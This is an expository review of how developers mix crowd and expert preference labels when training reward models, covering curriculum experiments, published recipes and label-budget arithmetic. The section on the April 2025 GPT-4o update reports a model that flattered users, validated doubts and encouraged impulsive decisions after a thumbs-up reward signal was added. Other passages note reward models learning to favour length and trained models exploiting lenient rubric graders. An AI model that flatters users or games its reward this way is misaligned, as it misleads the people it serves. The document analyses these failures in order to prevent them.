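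*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) bears more directly on the choice between staged and pooled training. In more than 250 runs, the researchers continued to train language models on web text plus a fixed amount of mathematical text. They either saved the mathematics for a separate final stage or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text. Mixing gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout, but the separate stage did better when the rate stayed constant. Both cases used the same amounts of each kind of text, so the learning rate alone reversed the result.

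The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after adding mathematical text and reducing it only near the end. In all 19 comparisons, the best decay took up the last 10% to 40% of the period with mathematical text. Similarly, the learning rate in Wang and colleagues' earlier translation runs began to fall at 2 million steps, when the model was already training on the cleanest 28% of pairs.

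Two other experiments with language models also show that placing good data at the very end can backfire. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), extra curated text in the last 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point. With cosine decay, the same text slightly lowered the score. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) retrained a model several times, placing the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time. The best place depended on the learning-rate schedule and could be well before the end.

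A developer can avoid tiny steps in the expert stage by running it separately with its own learning rate. The learning-rate schedule of the crowd-label stage may still matter. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if the learning rate had not decayed during pretraining, even though decay can make the model score better before fine-tuning. For a reward model, this suggests keeping the learning rate constant on the crowd labels and reducing it only toward the end of the expert stage. The idea is easy to try, but none of these experiments used preference labels.

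### Easy and hard preference pairs

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how the order of training examples affects reward models. They built pairs of responses at three levels of difficulty, without human labels. For easy pairs, they told a language model to write one good response and one bad one, so they knew in advance which should win. For hard pairs, the model wrote two responses without such guidance, and an AI judge chose between them. Medium pairs combined a guided response with an unguided one.

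They trained reward models on these pairs in four stages, then used each reward model to train a language model. GPT-4o judged how often the trained language model's responses beat those of the original. The figures below are averages over tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization.

| Order of the stages | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
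| Easy to hard | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Random order of stages | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| Hard to easy | 79% | 81% | 89% |

These are large differences for the same pairs in a different order. But the winning order put the hard pairs last, and the AI judge made more mistakes on those, so the noisy labels also came last. If the early labels in a reward model's training had the most influence, this would be a reason to start with clean labels rather than crowd labels.

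Another explanation is that the last stage of training matters most and should resemble how the reward model is used in reinforcement learning. There it scores unguided responses, and the hard pairs are made up of such responses. If so, a final stage of expert labels on realistic responses should work even better, since those labels are accurate as well as relevant. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right because difficulty, noise and realism all increased together.

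Lin and colleagues did not train a reward model on all four types of pair shuffled together. They did compare sorting with shuffling on the AI-judged pairs alone, where sorting from easy to hard raised the average win rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on how they measured difficulty. The harm from a bad order may therefore be larger than the benefit of a good one.

*mR3* (2025) compares reward models trained on the same data in fully random order, from easy to hard, from hard to easy, and with English examples first. The models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Training from easy to hard gave the best results on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs. The researchers counted an example as hard if another language model rarely judged it correctly, so this test, too, sorted examples by difficulty and not by who had labeled them.

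The order of training examples can also affect what a model is good at. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on logic puzzles with checkable answers, so label noise played no part. Models trained from easy to hard did better on hard puzzles, and those trained from hard to easy did better on easy ones. Uniform mixing did better overall than either order. Repeating earlier puzzles, equal to 20% of the data, mainly preserved skills from the earlier stages. A developer who wants a reward model to stay good at judging everyday chat could likewise mix some crowd pairs into the expert stage.

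### Leaving out the hard pairs

Some preference pairs may be too difficult to be worth including. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained models on half of the pairs, calculated the models' loss on the other half, and counted pairs with a high loss as difficult.

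Models trained on pairs sorted from easy to hard improved at first, then got worse once they reached the difficult pairs. Training on only the easier half in random order worked about as well as the sorted run did at its best point. The gain therefore came mainly from leaving out hard pairs, as with the mislabeled images in the study by Wu and colleagues. Training on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama model. Adjusted for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points. The researchers acknowledge that their method tends to favor longer responses.

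Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed the model's ability and are not simply mislabeled. As evidence, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. This shows only that most of those labels were not wrong, because reversing every label also spoils the correct ones. Their comparison of model sizes is better evidence. Keeping 64% of the data worked best for a model with 3 billion parameters, while keeping 81% worked best for one with 14 billion, so larger models could make use of harder pairs.

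This kind of filter would be risky on a mixture of crowd and expert labels. Models trained mostly on crowd labels predict the crowd's verdict, so an expert label that contradicts the crowd has a high loss. The filter would treat the experts' corrections as difficult pairs and remove them first. Applying the filter only to the crowd labels would avoid this problem.

Other researchers define difficulty by how close the two responses are in quality. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), pairs with small differences are common and harmful in public preference datasets, and filtering by quality and consistency improves results across models. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that such pairs are still useful with the right training. This disagreement affects how to spend expert budgets, because these are often the pairs a developer would send to an expert. An accurate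 label on such a pair may be useful even when an AI judge's guess is not.

A milder alternative is to keep doubtful labels but make the model less sure of them. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained a music reward model first on AI labels and then on 6,647 human-labeled examples. The first stage used label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. This discourages very large score differences, so it may also leave less to undo when training on the human labels.

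### Training on easy items for use on hard ones

Developers may need fewer expert labels if models trained on easy items also do well on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including by school grade. The models often did relatively well on the hard questions, sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions. Because hard questions cost more to label and are mislabeled more often, collecting easy ones can be the better choice even for a developer who cares mainly about hard ones.

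*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applies this idea to reward models. It trains them on easy problems, then uses them to choose among a language model's answers to harder problems, or to provide rewards in training. The approach assumes that human labels on easy problems are reliable.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that easy pairs alone are not enough to train a good reward model. They compared reward models trained on equal numbers of pairs and measured how often each model agreed with human labels, averaged here over their three tasks.

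| Training pairs | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs only, winner known in advance | 67% | 73% |
| Hard pairs only, labeled by an AI judge | 66% | 76% |
| Easy to hard, in four stages | 73% | 82% |

The smaller model learned as much from clean, easy pairs as from noisy, hard ones, while the larger model learned slightly more from the hard pairs. This fits the finding that larger models can use harder examples. Both models did much better when trained on the full range of pairs.

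A model also can't learn facts from easy questions if those facts appear only in hard ones. A model trained to judge answers about common colds may apply the same standards of evidence and clarity to answers about a rare disease, but it still needs facts about that disease. Pretraining supplies some of those facts, which may be why easy training data worked so well for Hase and colleagues.

Easy items are also hard to identify, because when every crowd worker believes a false claim, the item looks easy by any measure based on agreement. A developer who relies on crowd labels for easy items could have experts check a random sample of those labels, including pairs on which every worker agreed.

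### No direct test on reward models

No published experiment appears to have compared crowd-first, expert-first and pooled training of reward models on the same set of crowd and expert labels. The closest experiments each lack at least one part of this comparison.

| Experiment | Both orders | Mixed run | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | The same data in every run |
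| Web text sorted by quality (Luo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Preference labels |
| Reward models that reason (*mR3*) | Yes | Yes | Separate cheap and expert labels |
| Graded preference pairs (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | For hard pairs only | Accurate labels on the hard pairs |
| Ratings and preferences (*HelpSteer2-Preference*) | Yes | No | Labelers of different expertise |
| Document ranking (Dehghani and colleagues) | No | Yes | Cheap labels from people, and a pretrained language model |

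Given the results of the learning-rate experiments, researchers running the test proposed earlier would also have to tune the learning-rate schedule separately for each order and for the pooled run. If they used one schedule for all of them, a decay that suits shuffled data could make expert-last training look useless, and a constant learning rate could make it look better than pooling even if a well-tuned pooled run would have matched it.

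## What developers have done, and what went wrong

Developers have had to combine cheap and expert labels without the comparison that would show how best to do it. Several have published their methods. Most of the experiments so far used smaller systems than these developers did, and the developers were trying to build the best model they could, so their reports show what seemed to work in practice. The reports rarely include the extra training runs needed to show why.

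### Public data first, then everything together

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its open chat models. Meta started with no preference labels of its own, so it trained its first reward models on public datasets. These held about 1.5 million comparisons, more than a million of them from Stack Exchange. Meanwhile, paid annotators wrote prompts, compared two responses from Meta's models and recorded how much better the preferred one was. Their labels arrived in weekly batches and eventually numbered about 1.4 million.

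Although Meta started with public data, it trained each final reward model in a single pass over a mixture of sources, not on public data first. One model was for helpfulness and the other for safety. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness labels, mixed in equal parts with data from its safety labels and the public datasets. The safety model used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. Including that 10% particularly improved accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

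Meta's researchers kept the public data because they saw no sign that it did harm, and they hoped it would make the reward model harder to exploit. They tried many mixtures but published no scores for the alternatives. Meta's own labels also came from annotators following guidelines, not from specialists, so the mixture combines two kinds of general judgment.

Meta made the opposite choice for its demonstrations, the example answers that a chat model learns to imitate before RLHF. It used 27,540 of its own examples instead of millions of public ones and got notably better results. This may be because a model copies mediocre demonstrations but can still learn from a preference pair when both responses are mediocre. As Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be better than the other one.

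*Llama 2* also reports a failure of training in stages, though in the chat model rather than the reward model. Meta trained the third RLHF version only on the best responses from the second, and it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta said that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but gave no figures.

### Preference pretraining at Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its reward model in two stages, first on a vast set of comparison pairs and then on better-annotated pairs (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Qwen Technical Report*). The first stage followed Anthropic's preference model pretraining. For the second, the team sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags to select a varied, balanced set. Qwen models of different sizes wrote the responses, annotators scored them under a standard guideline, and the team turned the scores into pairs.

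The team tested the reward model after each stage. The figures are percentages of test pairs judged correctly.

| Test | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own pairs, responses from before RLHF | 62.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen's own pairs, including responses from after RLHF | 61.6 | 69.7 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, base set | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, online set | 65.4 | 64.6 |
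| OpenAI's summary comparisons | 69.6 | 70.0 |

The second stage taught the model to agree with Qwen's annotators, but made it agree slightly less with Anthropic's. This resembles the result in *WorldPM*, where fine-tuning erased part of what the model had learned from web votes. But the table leaves out a model that skipped the first stage, so it can't show whether the pretraining was worth doing or left errors behind. Qwen researchers made that comparison two years later in *WorldPM*.

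### Human labels first at Skywork

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues reversed the usual order of data collection, with human-checked labels first and AI labels after them.

The developers started from an existing collection of 80,000 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a user would want, and how to judge this particular case. Human annotators then checked the labels. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine, have an AI model run any code, and make the final decision themselves.

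In each of the eight rounds, the reward model's results on the human-checked pairs determined which unchecked pairs the AI judges would label next. If the reward model gave the right response in a human-checked pair a probability p of winning, the number of similar pairs to retrieve was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

The method retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, four for a narrow success at p = 0.6, and one for a confident success at p = 0.9. Several AI judges then voted on each retrieved pair.

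After these rounds, the researchers applied two automatic filters to tens of millions of public pairs. Under the first, a pair kept its original label if that label matched the prediction of the best reward model so far. Otherwise, the pair went to the AI judges. The second filter used another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. A label passed if it matched this model's prediction and that of either the AI judges or the best reward model. In total, 26 million of 40 million pairs remained.

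If the reward model and the original label both favor length, they agree, so the first filter doesn't send the pair to a judge. The second filter offers some protection against this shared bias because its extra model learned only from checked labels, but it can't catch errors that the human annotators also made.

Of the resulting reward models, the version with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In an earlier version of the project, training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the collection, was enough to beat the previous best. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data gave no improvement.

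The researchers also tested parts of the method separately, using only the first round because repeating all eight would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the AI judges similar human-checked pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over ordinary AI judging. The researchers could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models as judges at scale, and today's models are better still, so the advantage of human checking may have shrunk.

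A further test varied what the annotators had to work with.

| Information and tools for annotators | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with the notes on the task | 72.1 |
| The full rules, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The same people labeled a different set of pairs in each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before this relabeling, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgment could be chance. The 3.2-point gain from the full rules is much too large to be chance. Good tools and enough time apparently made ordinary annotators far more useful, so a developer should compare experts with annotators who have both, not only with a hurried crowd.

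Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels of pairs that the filters had rejected. Adding the reversed pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the suspicious pairs that Min and colleagues rechecked had correct labels, which reversal would have made wrong. The Skywork filters may have been better at finding wrong labels, but Liu and colleagues had no budget to check the reversed pairs by hand.

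None of this tests whether the order of training matters. The developers collected the human labels first, but they trained the final reward models on the whole curated set in one run. The recipe is closer to data weighting, because the small trusted set mainly helps determine which cheap labels to keep or correct.

### Recruiting specialists at Nvidia

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 pairs, partly labeled by specialists. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and the entry requirements differed for each kind of prompt.

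| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist qualification |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |

Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement among the remaining labels was very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the filtering had removed disagreements. On specialist questions, this filtering can also discard correct labels, such as when only one engineer out of five notices a bug and that engineer's label is dropped as an outlier.

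The annotators also had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset has no specialist labels in several fields where a developer would most want them.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately to see what it contributed. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which both have sections on code. RM-Bench also has a set of hard pairs in which the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted.

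| Training labels | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, code | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 63.1 | 59.5 | 67.5 |
| STEM only | 68.5 | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| Code only | 65.5 | 54.8 | 52.2 |
| General, STEM and code | 69.3 | 66.7 | 71.1 |

The model trained only on software engineers' labels scored 12 points lower on JudgeBench's coding questions than the one trained on STEM labels. JudgeBench has only 42 coding questions, so the gap amounts to five questions. The result is clearer on hard pairs, where the worse response looks better. The first model scored 52.2% on those, close to chance.

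Wang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were to blame. They had told the engineers to consider whether the code worked, had enough comments and followed good style. The benchmarks measure only correctness. Comments make a response longer, so a model trained on these labels could easily learn to reward length. If that is what happened, the engineers were right by the criteria they were given, which differed from the benchmarks'. A developer has to decide which criteria matter before paying specialists to apply them.

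Training on all four parts together also worked less well than training on the best subset for each benchmark. The pooled model scored 78.5 on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4 for a model trained on the multilingual labels alone. On JudgeBench it scored 68.9, compared with 73.7 for a model trained on the three English parts. A different type of model, which writes a critique before giving its scores, did better with all four parts, scoring 82.7 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench. Writing the critique first may help a model apply different standards to different kinds of prompt.

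The researchers then used two of the reward models to train a language model, and the ranking changed. The multilingual reward model was much better at ignoring length, but the English one improved the language model more on Arena Hard, a test with difficult user requests. The score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. An AI judge scores Arena Hard, and such judges can favor long answers, so some of the English reward model's advantage may come from a bias it shares with the judge.

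This is useful evidence about specialist labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The parts differ in their prompts and instructions as well as their annotators, and a separate company supplied the multilingual labels. Testing that effect would require engineers and non-engineers to judge the same code.

Nvidia's later recipes mix these labels with cheaper ones. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For some of the rest, the researchers had a stronger language model write the bad response and a weaker one write the good response, because otherwise the two responses would have been too easy to tell apart.

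*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combined HelpSteer3, some of the public votes from Arena, and machine-generated safety data to train a reward model that reasons before it scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same three sources. It also adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus to short, high-quality responses. The bonus corrects a likely bias after the reward model is trained, without more expert labels.

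### Criteria that experts write

An expert can also write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and have an AI model grade responses against it. For example, a rubric may require an answer about chest pain to tell the patient to seek emergency care. Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 possible pairs for an expert to compare, but the model can grade all sixteen with one rubric. The rubric also records the expert's reasons, which a preference label doesn't.

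*Rubricon* (2026) shows one way to divide the work between models and experts. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter language model with rewards based on rubrics that other models had written, then graded its answers to held-out health questions against rubrics written by experts. The model did better when trained on Rubricon's rubrics than on those from the strongest competing method at every point they checked.

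This design uses expert judgments only for testing. The experiment compared two kinds of machine-written rubrics, so it can't show how much better or worse expert-written ones would be for training. The same AI model also graded the answers in both training and testing. If that grader gives too much credit to answers that merely mention a criterion, the trained model could learn to exploit this, and its test score would rise too. Having physicians grade a sample of the answers would reveal the problem.

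In laboratory reports, "expert" can also refer to a model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it mostly means a specialized model. The developers trained more than ten of these, for subjects such as mathematics and programming, and then taught a single model to imitate them all. But when they tested the model on programming contests, they used test cases built by "domain experts", presumably people. Such test cases grade a program by running it, so its style can't affect the score.

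### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of a cheap signal going wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

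The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

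A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the candid answer wins by 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

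OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. Its automatic tests looked good, but none of them measured it. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each model before release, said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results from users, and later called that decision wrong.

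The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics are good.

The user trial is the most instructive part for a developer using cheap labels. It measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, the same kind of judgment that had helped cause the problem. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. The testers' unease was the only sign that came from a different source, and it was too vague to outweigh the numbers. A few hundred expert judgments on whether responses were too agreeable might have given the testers a measurement to support their concern.

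The episode provides little evidence about training order. The signals acted together, so it shows the effects of mixing and weighting them, not of training on cheap labels and then on expert ones. The testers judged the finished model and supplied no training labels, and they were experts in how the model should behave, not in a subject such as medicine. OpenAI also went back to an older version instead of trying to train the flattery away. The case is therefore no evidence for or against lock-in, because nobody outside the company can know whether a later stage of expert labels would have removed the flattery.

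### How far to trust such records

When developers change several things at once, even a frank account of the project can't show which change caused the result. OpenAI could say only that its changes "may have played a part" when combined. Each week, Meta had new labels, a new reward model and often a new chat model to collect responses from, so any of these could explain an improvement in the reward model.

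Published recipes are also a biased sample, because they mostly describe models that were good enough to release. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that they don't use in their final models. Some of those labels may have come from experts and failed to improve a reward model already trained on cheap ones. Such failures would be valuable evidence about lock-in, but developers have little reason to publish them.

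According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and outsiders don't know how the latest models balance human and AI labels. Without the labels, nobody else can retrain the reward model on them in a different order.

Developers may use expert labels last because those labels arrive last, not because they think this order improves training. Vendors typically deliver labels in weekly batches, and Lambert reports that developers have to book work in high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

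## How to spend a fixed expert budget

Developers often have to book specialists weeks ahead, so they must plan their spending before they know how well the reward model will work. They need to decide how many expert labels to buy, which pairs the experts should judge, which experts to hire, and how many labels to set aside for testing. Of these choices, researchers have studied the number of labels most carefully, though their experiments used small models instead of crowds and answer keys instead of experts. Developers have nothing better than arithmetic to guide some of the other choices.

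### How many expert labels to buy

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced each kind of label and looked for the best way to divide a budget between them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in two stages, first on weak labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then on correct labels. A correct label cost one unit and a weak label a tenth of a unit. The tasks were reading and everyday-reasoning questions, converted to two-way choices.

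The best way to spend the budget depended on its size. With a small budget, buying only weak labels worked best, because the money bought too few correct labels to train on. With a medium budget, a mix of the two worked better than either kind alone. With a large budget, weak labels no longer helped. The last two columns below are calculated from the prices, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

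| Budget in units | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak and correct labels bought | Share of money spent on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 170 and 0 | 0% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 650 and 0 | 0% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 1,217 and 135 | 53% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 421 and 983 | 96% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0 and 4,097 | 100% |

The share of labels can be misleading about where the money goes: in the row for 257 units, only one label in ten is correct, but those labels take more than half of the budget. If N is the total number of labels, the cost is 0.9N × 0.1 + 0.1N × 1 = 0.19N. Setting this equal to 257 gives about 1,353 labels, of which 1,217 are weak and 135 correct.

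At *JudgmentBench*'s price of $32 per expert-labeled pair, 257 units would be about $8,200 and 1,025 units about $33,000. A crowd label at $1.30 would cost about a twenty-fifth as much as an expert label. Mallen and Belrose tested ratios above and below that one, but not the ratio itself. When weak labels cost a hundredth as much as correct ones, 17 units were enough to reach 70% accuracy, compared with 65 units when weak labels cost a tenth as much. When weak labels cost half as much, 257 units were enough for only 63%, and by 1,025 units it was best to buy no weak labels.

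When the weak labels came from a better model with 4 billion parameters, training on them alone worked well, and mixing in correct labels helped less.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew but didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, since that service may differ from their own training in other ways. As in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, pretraining had probably covered much of the material, so teaching a model an expert's unwritten professional standards could take many more labels.

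With a budget of 65 units, putting two weakly labeled examples in the prompt during training and testing raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at almost no extra cost. The quality of those two examples' labels made little difference.

The experiment's results may not carry over to reward models, because its tasks had correct answers and its weak labels came from a small model, whose mistakes differ from a crowd's. The budgets exclude the 8,000 correct labels used to train that model, though those labels would cost more than anything in the table. Each row gives the best result at or below the stated budget, so the winning run may have cost less, and picking the best of several mixtures inflates its score. The error margins of one to three points are too large to distinguish a mixture with 90% weak labels from one with 80%.

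The comparison is also between runs that cost the same, so a run with fewer weak labels had a larger number of correct ones. Weak labels disappear from the best mixture at 4,097 units, but this may be because they added nothing rather than because they did lasting harm, so the result is not evidence of lock-in.

### Adjusting the mix along the way

No developer knows in advance where a new project falls in such a table. Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues (2023), in *Full or Weak annotations?*, found a way to learn this during the project. They worked on image segmentation, in which a model marks the exact outline of each object in a picture. Drawing the outlines by hand takes minutes per image and sometimes a doctor's knowledge, while naming the objects costs about a hundredth as much. Their method spends the budget in installments:

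1. Buy a first batch of both kinds of label.
2. Train several models on random subsets of the batch, with different numbers of each kind.
3. Fit a curve that predicts performance from the two numbers.
4. Use the curve to choose the mix for the next installment, then repeat.

The result came very close to that of the best fixed mix, which a developer could have found only by trying them all. The curve starts from the assumption that performance grows with the logarithm of each number:

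performance = a × log(bW + 1) + c × log(dS + 1),

where W and S are the numbers of weak and strong labels, and a, b, c and d are fitted to the results. If a and c are positive, both kinds of label always help a little, so this formula alone can't reproduce the finding that weak labels eventually become useless. The method adds a flexible correction that can capture such departures if the data show them. Its weak labels were also accurate, only less detailed, so nothing in these experiments resembles a crowd that prefers the wrong answer.

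The approach suits expert labels that arrive in weekly batches. After the first 400 expert pairs, a developer could train reward models on 100, 200 and 400 of them, combining each amount with 10,000 and then 20,000 crowd pairs. Another 400 expert pairs would cost $12,800, and another 20,000 crowd pairs would cost $26,000. If the last doubling of expert pairs added three points and the last doubling of crowd pairs added one, the next part of the budget should go to experts. The extra training runs require only computing time.

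### Sending experts the uncertain pairs

Mallen and Belrose found little benefit in reserving expert labels for the items the model was least sure about. After the weak-label stage, they bought correct labels for the items on which the model's prediction was closest to 50%. With a budget of 257 units, accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% for items chosen at random. They found no gain at the other budgets, and none at 257 units when weak labels cost half as much as correct ones. The method also makes experts wait until the first stage of training is over.

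Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, reported much larger gains with a reward model. GPT-4o first labeled every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels. The researchers then calculated a margin for each pair:

margin = r(response GPT-4o chose) − r(other response).

A large positive margin means that the reward model strongly agrees with the label. A margin near or below zero means that the label conflicts with what the model learned from the rest of the data. The researchers automatically reversed the labels with the most negative margins and sent the next most doubtful pairs to people. They then trained the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with clearly positive margins. They repeated this process for several rounds.

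On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when people labeled a selected 6% of the pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. When people labeled the same number of random pairs, the gain was about a sixteenth as large on the first dataset and a fifth on the second. But 6% of the first dataset is still nearly 10,000 pairs, which would cost about $309,000 at $32 each.

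Choosing doubtful pairs explains only part of this success. When the researchers kept the selection but stopped repeating the human labels and removing doubtful AI labels, accuracy on Anthropic's data after five rounds was 75.8%, hardly better than at the start, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The few human labels had almost no effect among the many AI labels, as expected when both are pooled for training. The randomly selected pairs in the comparison were also used without repetition or removal, so we can't tell how well they would have done with both.

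The human labels were also unusually clean. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that disagreed with its predictions, which were a quarter of Anthropic's labels and a fifth of the summary labels. They treated the resulting labels as correct. This removes many careless labels, but it also removes human judgments that are hard for a reward model to learn, which a developer might pay experts to provide. It is also easier to find mistakes with a reward model when another reward model helped define them.

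They found that spreading the human labels over several rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with buying them all at once, but very small batches brought no clear further benefit. This finding should carry over to an expert project more easily, and two or so rounds seem to be enough.

### Why active selection can fail

Choosing labels with the model's help is called active selection, and a model can be uncertain about a pair for two different reasons. Perhaps the responses are about equally good, in which case even perfect knowledge would leave the outcome close to 50%. Or perhaps the model hasn't yet learned what matters, and one label would teach it a lot. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested a rule that distinguishes the two. It keeps several plausible reward models and looks for pairs on which they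 disagree:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average H(each model's prediction).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for a prediction of 50% and 0 for a prediction of 0% or 100%. With two models, the rule works as follows.

| Predicted chance that A wins | H of the average | Average H | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
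| 90% and 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Ordinary uncertainty sampling gives the first two rows the same priority because both average 50%. Information gain is higher for the second row because an expert's answer there would show which model is closer to the truth.

Zhou and Biyik trained small reward models on simulated robot movements, choosing 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000. With simulated labels, choosing by information gain clearly beat choosing at random for three of the five methods they used to generate plausible models. Two simpler rules, which selected comparisons for high entropy or for disagreement between models, did not improve on random choice for the two most accurate methods. With labels from real crowd workers, active selection did not beat random choice for any of the five methods.

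The workers may have wanted different things, which a single reward function can't represent. All the models fitted the crowd's labels poorly, so there may have been little to gain from choosing better pairs. The result weakens the case for methods tested only on simulated labels, but it doesn't show that active selection would fail with a few consistent experts and a large language model.

The rule has a more basic problem, shown in the third row of the table. When every plausible model gives A a 90% chance, the rule provides no reason to ask an expert, even if B is better. If nearly all crowd workers believe a confidently stated false claim, a reward model trained on their labels will give the wrong answer a high probability of being better, and uncertainty sampling will put that pair at the bottom of the list for expert review.

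Disagreement among the workers also misses some of the crowd's mistakes. Members of the mixed crowd from earlier are right 80% of the time on most items but only 30% of the time on a misleading fifth. With five votes per pair, the crowd's mistakes are distributed as follows.

| Vote | Share of pairs | Majority wrong | Share of the crowd's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 29% | 35% | 48% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 19% | 36% |
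| 5 to 0 | 30% | 11% | 16% |

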